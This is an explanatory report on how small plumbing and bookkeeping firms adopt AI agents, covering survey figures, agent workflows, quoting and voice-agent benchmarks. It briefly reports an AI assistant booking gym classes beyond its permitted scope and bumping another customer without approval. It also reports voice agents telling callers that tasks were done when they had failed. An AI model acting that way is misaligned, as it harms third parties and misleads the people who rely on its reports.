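# AI agents in small trades and accounting firms: adoption, staged trust and safety practice

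## What does an AI agent do in a small firm?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools, such as an accounting program or an email account. In a plumbing or electrical business, it may answer a call and book the visit, or turn an enquiry into a quote. In a bookkeeping practice, it may sort a month of card payments into categories and list the ones that make no sense. Nearly all such products use a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more of it, which lets it process an untidy email and write a passable reply. The software around the model makes it an agent by letting it look things up and change things in other programs.

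"AI agent" has no agreed definition, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. That study, by the company that makes the Claude models, uses a working definition of an AI system with tools that let it take actions. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds a goal, some autonomy and the ability to adapt to changing inputs, and reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents that divide a larger job between them. The shortest definition comes from the programmer Willison's (2025) notes on an Anthropic workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop."

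### Chatbots, fixed rules and agents

A chatbot only writes a reply. An owner who asks one for a polite reminder to tomorrow's customer must still find the customer's number, paste the text into a message and send it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots from its definition of agents because the language model in them does not control the workflow.

Fixed-rule automation, by contrast, acts without help but only follows rules that somebody wrote in advance. For years, scheduling programs have texted customers the day before a job. If the calendar shows a job tomorrow, the program sends a set message to the customer's number, which doesn't require a language model. If the customer replies to ask whether the plumber could come after three and also look at the bathroom tap, the program does nothing because nobody wrote a rule for that.

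When a customer replies asking for a visit after three and mentions a tap, an agent can read the message, check the calendar, add the tap to the job notes and draft an answer. The model works out this sequence from the tools available to it, without a programmer specifying the steps in advance. OpenAI, which sells such models, flatteringly compares an agent to a seasoned investigator and a rules engine to a checklist.

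This flexibility makes an agent less predictable than a fixed rule, which does the same thing every time. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn in their joint guidance on agents that an agent may take different actions on identical requests. OpenAI, which sells agents, tells developers that a fixed-rule solution may be enough when a task does not call for judgement. Anthropic also sells them, and its *Building effective agents* recommends the simplest system that works. The day-before reminder should probably stay a fixed rule.

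Many products fall somewhere in between. Anthropic uses the word "workflow" for a system in which programmers fix the sequence of steps and the language model only carries out each one. A call-answering product that always takes a name, an address and a description of the fault, and then offers a slot, is closer to a workflow than to an agent, even if its seller calls it an agent. The label matters less to an owner than which programs the product can access and what it can do in them without approval.

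### The loop, step by step

This example uses an invented plumbing firm made up of the owner, a second plumber and an apprentice. The firm sends 20 quotes a month, and the owner writes them in the evening from a price book, the firm's list of labour rates, materials and markups. With an agent, the firm might prepare one of those quotes as follows.

1. The agent receives a goal. The owner types a request to draft a quote for the customer in Mill Lane who wants a new water heater. Alternatively, the owner sets a trigger in advance, so that every new enquiry starts a run.
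2. The software around the model passes it the goal, the firm's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model answers with a request to use one of them, here a search of the inbox for "Mill Lane". The model opens nothing itself. The surrounding software carries out the request through a connector, the link that lets an agent read from or write to another program.
3. The customer's email comes back as text and becomes part of what the model works from on its next turn. The next request goes to the price book, which returns a suitable heater and the labour rate.
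4. The agent fills in a form in the quoting program. The program rejects it, because the customer's record lacks a telephone number. That error message is a result like any other: the agent takes the number from the foot of the email, adds it to the record and submits the form again.
5. The agent reaches an approval step, a point at which it stops until a person accepts what it proposes to do. The owner reads the draft, remembers that the heater in that house is in the loft, adds two hours of labour and accepts.
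6. The agent sends the quote, receives confirmation that the email has gone, and ends the run with a short report.

Anthropic considers the results returned after each step most important, since they are the agent's only check on whether the step worked. A run may also stop early if the agent meets an obstacle and asks the owner a question, or if it reaches the developer's limit on the number of turns. OpenAI notes that when an old program has no connector, some models can operate it through the screen by clicking and typing, much as a person would.

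A telephone agent follows the same loop, with speech in place of email. Contractor's *The Rise of Agentic AI is Transforming the Skilled Trades*, written from the perspective of the software vendor Housecall Pro, gives the example of a water heater that fails at two in the morning. The agent takes the caller's details, assesses the urgency and books the visit, so the owner wakes up to a job instead of an annoyed voicemail. This is a vendor's illustration, unsupported by any test. It also has no approval step, which would be hard to include because nobody is awake at that hour to approve the booking.

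Each turn of the loop builds on the results of earlier turns, so an early mistake can carry through to later ones. Anthropic calls these compounding errors. The quote for Mill Lane took six tool requests: the inbox, the price book, the rejected form, the corrected record, the second form and the email. If, for illustration, each request has a 98% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, all six are right about 89% of the time (0.98⁶), and roughly two of the firm's 20 monthly quotes contain a mistake before the owner looks at them. The agent does correct some mistakes during the loop, as it did with the telephone number, but mostly those that trigger an error message, so it would probably miss a quote that lists the wrong heater at that heater's correct price.

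### The books

The second invented firm is a bookkeeping practice with two partners. It codes 400 transactions a month for one of its clients, a shop. Four terms describe most of that work.

The ledger is the full record of a business's money, arranged by account. An account here is a category, such as sales, rent or repairs, and not necessarily a bank account.

Coding a transaction means assigning a payment or receipt to the right account in the books. This is often clerical work, but a $240 payment to a builders' merchant looks the same on the bank statement whether it was for a repair to the shop, shelving that the business will use for years, or tiles for the shopkeeper's own bathroom. The tax treatment may differ in each case.

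Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money, such as the ledger and the bank statement, and explaining every difference. If a shop sells goods for $500 and the card processor pays out $485, the missing $15 is probably a fee, and the bookkeeper has to record it as one.

The month-end close is the work of completing, correcting and checking the month's books before anyone uses them for reports. It includes chasing missing receipts, coding the remaining transactions to the right accounts and reconciling each bank and card account.

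*Using Claude for your small business*, a tutorial from the vendor Anthropic, shows an owner asking Claude to close the books for March. The agent reads the transactions in QuickBooks, an accounting program, and the settlements in PayPal, matches them by amount and date, and lists any left unmatched. It also flags transactions without a category, likely duplicates and expenses without a receipt. The owner explains each flag, and the agent updates a spreadsheet and writes a one-page summary for the accountant. The agent does not change the ledger, so the owner and the accountant make any corrections. The tutorial contains no error rates, so it shows what the product is meant to do, but not how well it does it.

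Pairing entries by amount and date also misses coding errors. The $240 payment to the builders' merchant appears in the ledger and on the bank statement, so the two entries match even if the ledger has the payment under the wrong account. All 400 of the shop's transactions could reconcile to the cent with a dozen of them miscoded, so a person or software has to check the coding separately.

### Reading, drafting and committing

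An agent's work in either firm is reading, drafting or committing. Reading fetches information without changing the firm's records. Drafting produces something that has no effect until a person or a later step uses it. Committing puts a draft into effect by sending the quote, posting the entry to the ledger or paying the bill.

| | Plumbing firm | Bookkeeping practice | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
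| Reading | Looks up a price or a free slot | Fetches the bank statement | None yet, though later steps may rest on it |
| Drafting | Saves a quote for the owner | Proposes an account for each payment | A person edits or deletes the draft |
| Committing | Sends the quote, confirms the visit | Posts entries, pays a supplier | From a small correction to lost money |

The last row covers a wide range of actions, which differ in how reversible they are. A reversible action, such as saving a draft, is one that can be easily undone. A payment is not reversible in this sense, and neither is a sent quote, because the customer may hold the firm to the price. A posted ledger entry is in between. The bookkeeper can correct it in a minute in the same week, but correcting it after the client has filed a tax return based on it takes much more work.

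An agent can also cause trouble for people outside the firm. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had set up to book gym classes. The assistant booked beyond the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. A plumber's agent with write access to the calendar could do much the same by moving one customer's visit to make room for a more urgent one.

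The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for building connectors, lets the maker label a tool as read-only, or as destructive rather than merely additive. The program that runs the agent can then let it look up a price at once but ask for confirmation before it deletes a file. These labels are only hints. Many makers leave them out, and a dishonest maker can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. The labels also fit office work imperfectly, because sending a quote destroys nothing. A maker could fairly label that tool additive, and a program that asked for confirmation only before destructive actions would send the quote without asking. OpenAI suggests a scale that suits a small firm better. It rates each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it can write as well as read, whether the action is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money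 is at stake.

Irreversible actions are rare overall. From a sample of nearly a million tool requests by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the requests, and close to half came from software development, where a single run may edit files many times. The figure is not reassuring for an owner, because one of the six requests needed for the Mill Lane quote was an email to a customer.

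### Nobody to check

Most published advice on agents assumes staff that a small firm does not have. OpenAI wrote its guide for product and engineering teams, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote theirs for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The plumbing firm has no IT staff, so its owner would choose the agent, connect it to the inbox and the bank, write its instructions and read its drafts after a day on site. Anthropic assures small businesses that Claude can read only what the user's own account in each program can read. That limits access in a large company, but the owner of a three-person firm can usually open everything.

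Often there is also no second person to check the first. Accountants have an old principle for this, separation of duties, which holds that nobody should both make and approve a payment. One person enters the supplier's bill and prepares the transfer, and another compares the two and releases the money. The rule guards against theft, but it catches honest mistakes as well, such as a bill that somebody has entered twice. The two partners of the bookkeeping practice can follow it if they take the trouble. In the plumbing firm the owner orders the parts, enters the bill, pays it and reads the bank statement. (The Australian guidance uses the same phrase for a division of roles among software agents, which is a different thing.)

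An agent could restore some of the separation of duties that a small firm lacks. If the agent prepares each payment and the owner checks the bill itself, not only the agent's summary, before approving it, two parties are involved instead of one. An agent could also remove what little separation there was. Suppose the same agent enters the bills, schedules the payments and reconciles the bank account, and it misreads a bill for $1,480 as $1,840. The ledger and the bank statement then both show $1,840, so the reconciliation shows no difference, and only the bill has the right amount.

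## How many small firms use agents, and for which work?

In surveys of American small firms, the share using AI ranges from under 20% to more than 80%, and hardly any of the surveys cover agents. One that did, by a web-hosting company that also sells AI products to small firms, found that 16% of owners were using an agent. That figure is probably too high for small firms as a whole.

### The main counts

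The lowest survey figures come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms of every size whether they used AI in any business function. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% said they did, and 20% to 23% expected to within six months, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Use was highest in large firms, at 37% of those with 250 or more employees. *Census Data Shows Smallest Firms Leading Small-Business AI Adoption* (Johnson, 2026) reports from the same survey that the smallest firms were ahead of mid-size ones. Both findings can be true if use is lower in mid-size firms than in either the smallest or the largest.

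The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* found that 46% of firms with 1 to 499 employees were using AI in the autumn of 2025. Another 15% planned to start within a year, and a third had no plans to.

Business groups and companies that sell to small firms report still higher rates of AI use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business Report 2025* (2025) puts the share at 58%, up from 40% in 2024 and 23% in 2023. (A newer edition, *Empowering Small Business* (2026), came out in October.) *Small Business Owners Are More Confident In Their Own Companies* (2026), a survey by the payroll company Gusto, puts it at about two-thirds. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 76% of surveyed participants in the bank's own small-business programme used AI. The Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, an advocacy group,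 found 82%, according to ColoradoBiz's *Small business AI adoption grows, boosts revenue survey finds* (2026).

Payment records also show how many firms buy AI services. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua, 2026) examined payments by firms with business accounts at Chase, the American bank, and found that 17.7% had ever bought an AI service by December 2025. Intuit, the maker of QuickBooks, has both survey answers and payment records. In its *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026), 77% of US businesses say they use AI regularly, but only 12% of those with payment records had paid for a dedicated AI tool.

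The figure for agents comes from Bluehost (2026), the web-hosting company.

| Sponsor | When | Who is in the sample | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, reported by TechInformed | December 2025 to May 2026 | US businesses of all sizes | Use of AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| Federal Reserve Banks | September to November 2025 | 5,248 firms with 1–499 employees | The business or any employee currently uses AI for work | 46% |
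| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 2025 | US small businesses | Use of AI | 58% |
| Gusto (payroll) | August to September 2026 | 1,731 US owners with 24 or fewer employees | Any use, from light testing upwards | About two-thirds |
| Goldman Sachs (bank) | January to February 2026 | 1,256 participants in its own programme | Use of AI | 76% |
| Intuit QuickBooks (accounting software) | January 2026 | US small and midsize businesses | Regular use, including free tools and built-in features | 77% |
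| SBE Council, reported by ColoradoBiz | Published March 2026 | More than 500 employers | Use of AI | 82% |
| Wheat and colleagues (Chase payment records) | 2019 to December 2025 | 4.6 million firms | At least one payment, ever, for an AI service | 17.7% |
| Intuit QuickBooks (payment records) | 2021 to 2025 | US businesses with observed payments | Payment for a dedicated AI tool | 12% |
| Bluehost (web hosting) | 2026 | 350 owners | An AI agent already at work in the business | 16% |

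### Why the figures differ several-fold

Suppose the owner of a three-person plumbing firm uses a free chatbot to soften the wording of awkward emails. The firm's scheduling program gained an AI feature in its last update, but nobody in the firm has ever paid for an AI product. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2025 Small Business Credit Survey* (2025) would correctly count the firm as an AI user, because its definition includes "features of software you already use". Gusto's survey would too, because it counts even light testing. The firm would correctly be missing from the AI users in both sets of payment records, and it has no agent.

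Estimates of AI adoption depend on how often a firm must use AI to count as a user. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 88% of small and midsize firms in one sample have used AI at some time, 74% use it at least occasionally and 44% use it frequently. Secondhand accounts also define the same figure differently. Wheat and colleagues cite the Chamber's 58% as the share of firms that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, whereas TechInformed gives it as the share that use any AI and puts generative chatbots at 44%.

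Owners who answer these surveys may differ from those who don't. The Federal Reserve Banks reach firms through partner organisations and email lists, so they have a convenience sample, made up of whoever is available and willing. They weight the answers to match the country's small firms by size, age, industry, location and other characteristics, but weighting cannot correct the bias if owners who like new technology are more likely to answer online questionnaires. The questions on AI also came in an optional module at the end, which about a fifth of employers skipped. Goldman Sachs surveyed people who had joined a programme for ambitious small businesses and had time to attend it, so they may differ from other owners in a similar way. Gusto's margin of error is plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, according to Under30CEO's *Small Business Survey* (2026), but that covers only random sampling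 error, not bias in who agreed to take part.

In the Chase records, 26.1% of firms with employees had paid for AI by the end of 2025, against 15.3% of firms without. Revenue does not seem to explain the gap. Among firms with less than $250,000 in revenue, the figures were 27.6% and 14.3%. Wheat and colleagues suggest that sole traders lack the time to set up AI because they already do every other job in the business. Surveys limited to employers, such as the Federal Reserve's or the SBE Council's, will therefore tend to report higher adoption than surveys that include the self-employed.

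Survey dates explain only some of the difference between adoption figures. Intuit's measure of regular use in the United States rose from 48% in July 2024 to 77% in January 2026, but Gusto's broader measure barely changed. Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* (2026) puts the share of firms at least experimenting with AI at 64% in April 2025, and Gusto found about two-thirds some sixteen months later. Because Gusto counts firms that are only experimenting, most owners who were willing to try AI may already have been counted by 2025.

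### What firms say and what they pay for

Intuit's survey figure of 77% and the 12% from payment records are compatible, because the survey covers free tools and built-in features and the payment records don't. Most firms that describe themselves as regular users have probably never bought an AI product, and an owner's use of a free chatbot a few times a week is very different from using an agent with access to the ledger.

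Wheat and colleagues compiled a list of more than 500 AI tools and looked for payments to their makers. Their count is cumulative, so it includes firms that paid for one month in 2023 and then cancelled, but it misses firms that use only free tools or AI built into other software. They note that their adoption rate of 17.7% is in line with the Census Bureau's 17.8% for the same period. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their figure includes lapsed customers and the Census Bureau's includes users who pay nothing. Still, it makes percentages in the 70s and 80s look doubtful as estimates of serious use.

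Half of the firms that paid for AI in 2025 spent about $30 a month or less, and 63% spent $40 or less. Entry-level subscriptions to generative AI cost $20 to $30 a month, so a typical paying firm seems to have one subscription for one person. Some of these subscriptions now include agent features, but payment records don't show whether anyone has turned them on. Of the US businesses that Intuit recorded paying for AI in 2024, 86% were still paying in 2025.

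### Agents apart from AI in general

Of the 350 owners in Bluehost's sample, 276 (79%) knew of AI agents and 56 (16%) had one doing real work. If the 350 were a random sample of small firms, sampling error would put the true share with a working agent between about 12% and 20%. A bigger concern is that they may not be typical, since 87% of owners in the study use AI in some way, an even higher share than the SBE Council found.

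In Bluehost's study, 16% of respondents had an agent and 87% used AI, so about 18% of the AI users had an agent. If the same proportion held among the 46% of employers who use AI by the Federal Reserve's count, about 8% of all employers would have one. Using the Census Bureau's 17% to 20% instead gives 3% or 4%. These estimates are rough. The assumption that the proportion carries over is weak, the owners were describing their own software, and "agent" has no agreed definition. Still, 16% cannot be right for all firms if the Census Bureau's figure is anywhere near right, because nearly every firm that uses AI would then need to have an agent.

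Workers' reports also suggest that agent use is low. The Main Street AI Monitor, a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos, found that half of small-business workers use AI at work. Of these, according to MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 64% use it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and 26% for help with recurring tasks. Only 6% use it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement, or about 3% of all small-business workers. The share of firms using agents may differ, because one bookkeeper could run an agent for a whole practice.

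A survey by the research arm of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, found much more activity. Upwork looked separately at 195 leaders of companies with 10 to 99 employees. TechInformed reports that 41% of them were piloting agents for decision support and 34% for workflow automation, and no more than 3% had ruled out either use. About 62% were very or extremely confident about handing high-stakes tasks to an agent.

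The plumbing firm and the two-partner bookkeeping practice are both too small to have been included in Upwork's analysis. Its sample came from professional services, healthcare, manufacturing, retail and software, and included no building trades. Data analytics was the use that the most companies had taken beyond a pilot, at 27%. Only 69% of the leaders were confident that their management team agreed on what an AI agent is, so it is hard to know what the rest were piloting.

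### Which work

Writing and marketing are the most common uses of AI in the Federal Reserve's survey, reported by 83% of the firms that use it. Of these firms, 61% use AI for individual productivity, such as taking notes, and 51% for planning or analysis. Fewer use it for administrative functions, including accounting (38%, or about 17% of all employers), or for customer service (29%, or about 13% of all employers). The survey also reports that 21% use AI for process automation, but this is a poor measure of agent use because the questionnaire's example is programming the steps of a machine. Only 7% of the firms that use AI, or about 3% of all employers, described it as fully integrated into the business.

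Bluehost asked owners which tasks they would give an agent first. Website updates and marketing ranked highest, with customer service and inventory lower down. Bluehost sells websites, so it has an interest in that ranking, but other sources also report caution about customers. Under30CEO reports that owners surveyed by Gusto trust AI most with communication work and are warier of letting it handle figures or answer customers directly. *Small Businesses Are Using AI*, published by the small-business insurance seller Simply Business, describes owners who want to keep a person in charge of finances and customer trust.

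Yet PYMNTS lists customer service and bookkeeping among the four most common uses of AI in small firms. These findings are compatible if most of that use is drafting. An owner who asks a chatbot how to answer an angry customer and then sends the reply herself is using AI for customer service, and so is an owner whose agent answers the phone. Few of the surveys separate the two, although only the second owner has let AI make commitments on the firm's behalf.

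### Trades and accounting practices

Nobody independent of the companies that sell to plumbers or bookkeepers seems to have counted how many in either trade use agents. The closest substitute is the industry split in the Chase records. By 2025, 8.9% of construction firms had paid for an AI service, compared with 30.3% of professional services firms. Construction includes general builders as well as specialty trade contractors, and professional services includes accountants along with lawyers, architects and consultants, who could raise or lower the average.

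Older studies that Wheat and colleagues cite found a similar gap, with lower rates of AI use. One analysis of Census data put AI use at 1.4% in construction and agriculture, and the Brookings Institution put it at 3.1% in construction and 18.2% in professional, scientific and technical services. Construction firms that paid for AI mostly bought general-purpose generative tools, whereas professional firms also bought marketing, audio and customer-management products.

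The payment figures probably miss much of the most important use in both trades, because Wheat and colleagues left out AI features inside other software. If a plumber's scheduling program begins to answer calls, or an accountant's ledger program begins to suggest an account for each payment, the firm still pays a company that sells scheduling or accounting software, so it does not count as an adopter. The gap between the two industries is probably real, though, since it also appears in surveys.

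### Why firms hold back

Few employers with no plans to use AI cite cost as a reason. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 56% of these employers said that AI does not apply to their business, and 30% said they would rather not use it. Smaller shares cited difficulty in finding the right tool (19%), data security (18%), accuracy (17%) and cost (13%).

A year earlier, the survey had a single open question about AI, and owners gave longer answers. In *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026) sorted more than 8,500 of these answers by hand, with the help of searches for product names. The answers came from firms with and without employees. Nearly 40% of the firms were using AI or planning to, just over half were doing neither, and about a tenth gave answers too vague to classify.

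Many of the owners who did not use AI were willing to but faced obstacles. Some thought it was too expensive, though it was unclear whether they knew about the free versions. Others had no time to learn or to train staff, or did not know where to start; one wrote that "there is nobody to teach me". Firms in regulated fields such as health care worried about what the rules allow. A second group had decided against AI. Some had tried it and found it poor, some feared for their clients' confidential data, and many said that their customers want to deal with a person. One plumbing and heating company, however, expected AI to play a key role in several areas of its business.

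Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues could not tell which firms had refused AI after a proper trial and which did not know what the tools can do. For example, one restaurant saw no use for AI because it was a restaurant, while another was using it for marketing and menu ideas. The same uncertainty applies to the 56% who told the Federal Reserve a year later that AI does not apply to them.

Firms' worries about AI seem to change with experience. Among firms that already use AI, 46% named accuracy as a challenge, compared with 25% of those still planning to start. The firms planning to start were more concerned with finding suitable tools, which 54% named. Owners may not think of accuracy as a problem until they have seen a few confident wrong answers.

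Some owners use AI without having chosen it. One respondent complained that the firm's bookkeeping software adds AI to the desktop program and that the user cannot disable it. Another used only the AI tools that clients or essential software forced on the business. Others answered "not really" and then described AI tools they were clearly using. A survey can therefore miss people who use AI but do not think of themselves as users, and it can count people who would switch the feature off if they could.

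AI also enters firms through their staff. In the Main Street AI Monitor, 19% of workers said that employees exploring on their own had mostly driven its use, while 11% credited direction from the organisation. Written rules on AI are still uncommon. A quarter of the employers in Gusto's survey have them, up from 15% a year earlier. HR Partner, which sells personnel software, reports a similar share in *The State of AI in Small Business HR* (2026). Among the small teams it surveyed in the United States, Britain and Australia, 80% use AI and 23% have written rules. A rule about which tools staff may sign up for would not cover the AI feature in the complaint, because it was added to bookkeeping software the firm already had.

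## How do trades firms use agents for calls, quotes and scheduling?

Agents sold to plumbers and electricians handle the office work around a job, from the first call to the invoice. The software vendor Housecall Pro surveyed 248 home-service professionals and reported that 52% use AI for customer communication and 51% for estimates and quotes. These percentages seem to cover only people who already use AI, and they don't separate agents from chatbots.

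### One job from missed call to invoice

Suppose a woman calls the three-person plumbing firm because her water heater has started to drip. Both plumbers are out on jobs and nobody picks up, so the call forwards to an AI agent.

Wakeman, which sells call answering to contractors from $149 a month, describes how its agent should handle a call (Wakeman, 2026). The agent greets the caller in the firm's name, discloses that it is an AI and is recording the call, and asks about the fault, the location and how soon the caller needs help. It confirms the address and texts the details to the owner. If the firm has listed that kind of fault as urgent, the agent transfers the caller to the on-call phone. It can also add the visit to Jobber, a scheduling program, but only if the owner has turned on booking.

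Contractor's article, written from Housecall Pro's perspective, describes dispatching agents that use each technician's location, skills and workload and the customer's history, as well as free slots. Such an agent may choose a technician who has been to the house before over the nearest one. The plumbing firm has only two plumbers to choose between, plus an apprentice who must not go alone. That restriction should be a fixed rule in the scheduling program. According to Contractor (2026), customers can now also schedule visits without phoning, on the review site Yelp, through its new links to Housecall Pro and a rival program, ServiceTitan.

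Plumbers still diagnose faults on site themselves, but AI can help with parts. CBS News' *Trades in the Bay Area implementing AI to optimize service calls* (2026) describes Art of Comfort, a heating and cooling contractor whose senior technician uses AI to check whether the shop has a part and who sells it for less. The firm also keeps a record of each visit so that technicians can look it up when they see a similar fault.

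The 20 or so plumbers at Oak Creek Plumbing & Remodeling, a firm near Milwaukee, carry tablets with ChatGPT, according to Mena's CNN story *Your plumber has a new favorite tool*. They take photos or type observations during a visit, and ChatGPT uses these to draft the work proposal or invoice.

The follow-up comes between the two, when the customer has the quote but has not replied. AutoRev, another vendor, advertises an agent that keeps following up on its own until the sale closes. An owner would want to cap the number of reminders, if only because the law restricts automated calls and texts.

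| Step | The agent reads | The agent writes | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed call | The caller's answers and the firm's list of urgent faults | A job record and a text to the owner | Which faults are urgent |
| Booking | The calendar, locations and skills | A visit and a confirmation | Which slots the agent may fill, and whether to move another customer |
| Site visit | Earlier jobs at the address, stock and part prices | A summary for the plumber | What is wrong and what work it needs |
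| Quote | The voice note, photos, measurements and price book | A draft quote | The work, the hours, the price and whether to send it |
| Follow-up | The state of the quote and any reply | A reminder | Discounts, changes and when to stop |
| Invoice | The accepted quote and the job notes | A draft invoice | What to charge for extra work |

### Hearing the details correctly

An agent that books jobs by phone has to record the customer's address correctly. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested four voice systems on 200 tasks that involved taking down names, addresses, phone numbers and other details from simulated callers. A task counted as a success only if the system recorded the detail exactly in all three test conditions, which were an ordinary line, heavy background noise, and speech with interruptions and restarts. The systems succeeded on 60% of dates, 47% of phone numbers, 43%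 of times and 10% of addresses. A text agent got all 200 of the same tasks right, so the difficulty was in hearing the caller and repairing mistakes.

Half of the details were deliberately hard, and those percentages come from runs in which each agent chose for itself when to double-check. When Ray and Barres, who work for the AI companies Sierra and Mercor, instructed the agents to spell out or read back every detail and confirm it, overall success rose by 14 to 31 percentage points and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. The extra time is worthwhile for a plumber, but reading a detail back doesn't guarantee that the agent will get it right. In the runs without those instructions, agents that checked a misheard detail ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time, even though the simulated callers were cooperative and corrected them. The firm could also text the address to the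 caller, who would probably notice a wrong house number.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice systems on longer simulated calls to a utility's billing line, with two to four requests in each call. The systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of the calls. Street noise did no harm, but a television in the background cut average completion from 38.7% to 8.6%, partly because some agents responded to the television.

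Of the 2,072 calls that the simulated callers believed had succeeded, 54.2% had failed. A caller can hear the agent say it has recorded a payment but cannot see whether it did. A plumber's customer could likewise hang up believing that a Thursday visit is booked when it never reached the calendar, so an owner who listens to recordings would also need to check the calendar.

Meyer and colleagues, who all work at the company Veris AI, selected these billing calls for difficulty, and a plumbing booking is simpler. But *τ-Voice* (2026), which tested voice agents on customer-service tasks in areas such as retail and telecoms, also found a wide gap between speech and text. The best voice system completed 51% of tasks in clean audio and 38% in realistic audio, while a text model completed 85%.

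### How an agent drafts a quote

The owner has now seen the dripping heater, which is beyond repair. The draft quote takes shape in five steps.

1. The owner records a voice note in the van: a new heater of the same size, a new shut-off valve because the old one has seized, a few feet of pipe, disposal of the old tank, and two people for half a day. Photos of the label and the pipework go with it.
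2. The language model turns the note into a list of work, with an item and a quantity on each line.
3. For each line, the model searches the price book and picks an entry. A search for "shut-off valve" may return six sizes, and the agent has to settle the size from a photo or ask the owner. If no entry fits, it should leave the price blank and flag the line, because a language model can easily make up a plausible price.
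4. Ordinary software looks up the cost of each entry, multiplies it by the quantity and adds up the lines. It then applies the firm's markup, followed by sales tax on whatever the local rules tax.
5. The owner reads the draft, corrects it and sends it.

| Line | Quantity (from the model) | Unit cost (from the price book) | Line cost (from the software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
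| Valve, pipe and fittings | 1 set | $150 | $150 |
| Disposal of the old tank | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| Labour | 8 hours | $95 | $760 |
| Total cost | | | $2,000 |

The model is useful in the second and third steps because people describe the same job in many ways. It can connect "get rid of the old one" with the price book's entry for tank disposal, which a keyword search would miss. The fourth step, calculating the total, is better done in ordinary software. A language model working alone predicts a total as it predicts any other text, and although current models usually get a short sum right, a calculator always does. Using software also makes mistakes easier to trace, since a wrong total must come from an item, quantity, cost or setting that the owner can check.

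Prices should come from the price book for a similar reason. AutoRev claims its estimating agent learns a firm's pricing from every job the firm wins. Customers are more likely to accept a quote that is too low, so underpriced jobs will be overrepresented among the jobs a firm wins. An agent that learned only from won jobs could gradually lower the firm's prices.

### Margin and markup

Margin is profit as a share of the price, and markup is profit as a share of the cost. Owners and suppliers often use the two words loosely, and a price book may just have a box with "30%" in it. For the heater job, which costs the firm $2,000, the two readings give different prices:

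- 30% margin: $2,000 / (1 − 0.30) = $2,857
- 30% markup: $2,000 × 1.30 = $2,600

If the firm wants a 30% margin on a job that costs it $2,000 and the agent reads the figure as a markup, the firm's profit drops by $257, from $857 to $600, and its margin is 23%. At ten such jobs a month, the firm earns about $2,570 less. Nobody will find the mistake by adding up the quote again, because every sum in it is correct.

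The owner can prevent this by setting the formula once in the software, so the model doesn't have to interpret the percentage. The owner can then check the setting with a test job, where a cost of $2,000 should give a price of $2,857 before tax. If the program accepts only a markup, entering 42.9% gives the same price.

### Mistakes in a quote that adds up

Software that checks the sums will also pass these mistakes:

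- Omitted work. If the owner forgets to mention the seized valve, the agent has no reason to add one. The plumber discovers it with the water off and the customer watching.
- Stale material prices. Suppose the supplier now charges $1,180 for the heater and the price book still has $1,050. The job costs $2,130, and at a price of $2,857 the margin is about 25%.
- Wrong measurements. "Thirty feet" and "thirteen feet" sound alike in a noisy van, and a photo of a pipe run has no scale.
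- A promised arrival time. The agent offers Thursday at eight because the calendar is free, but the supplier delivers the heater at noon.

An agent can help catch outdated prices by comparing the price book with the latest supplier bills. Work missing from a quote is harder to catch, because usually only someone who has seen the job knows what was left out. A standard checklist for each common job that includes disposal, valves and access at least makes the agent ask about them.

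### Tests of AI on estimating

There is little independent evidence on estimating, and it is rather old. *CEQuest* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2025) tested five language models on 164 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about construction drawings and estimating. The best model, GPT-4.1, got 75% right. In one question, a concrete slab needed 5.33 cubic yards. GPT-4.1 and two other models chose 5, the nearest whole number, but estimators round up so that the concrete doesn't run out. Newer models would probably score higher, and a firm can avoid this mistake by putting the rounding rule in the software.

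A newer and much harder test comes from Handoff, which sells estimating software. Chicelli, Alves and colleagues (*Handoff-H1*, 2026) gave AI systems the drawings for ten houses and asked for a takeoff, the list of materials and quantities that an estimator prices. They compared the results with lists that professional estimators and Handoff's own experts had agreed on. The combined score below gives more weight to correct quantities than to finding every item.

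| | Items found | Quantity within 25%, among items found | Combined score | Plumbing score | Electrical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff's system | 86.1% | 78.8% | 81.6 | 94 | 81 |
| Professional estimators | 65.5% | 87.9% | 77.6 | 89 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best general model | 77.3% | 52.8% | 61.4 | 90 | 70 |

The general model found more items than the professionals did, but got the quantity roughly right for only about half of those it found. Multiplying the two shares gives about 41% of materials both found and adequately measured, against 58% for the professionals. Nearly all plumbing scores were high because fixtures are easy to count. The general models did much worse on framing and drywall, where an estimator has to derive quantities from dimensions.

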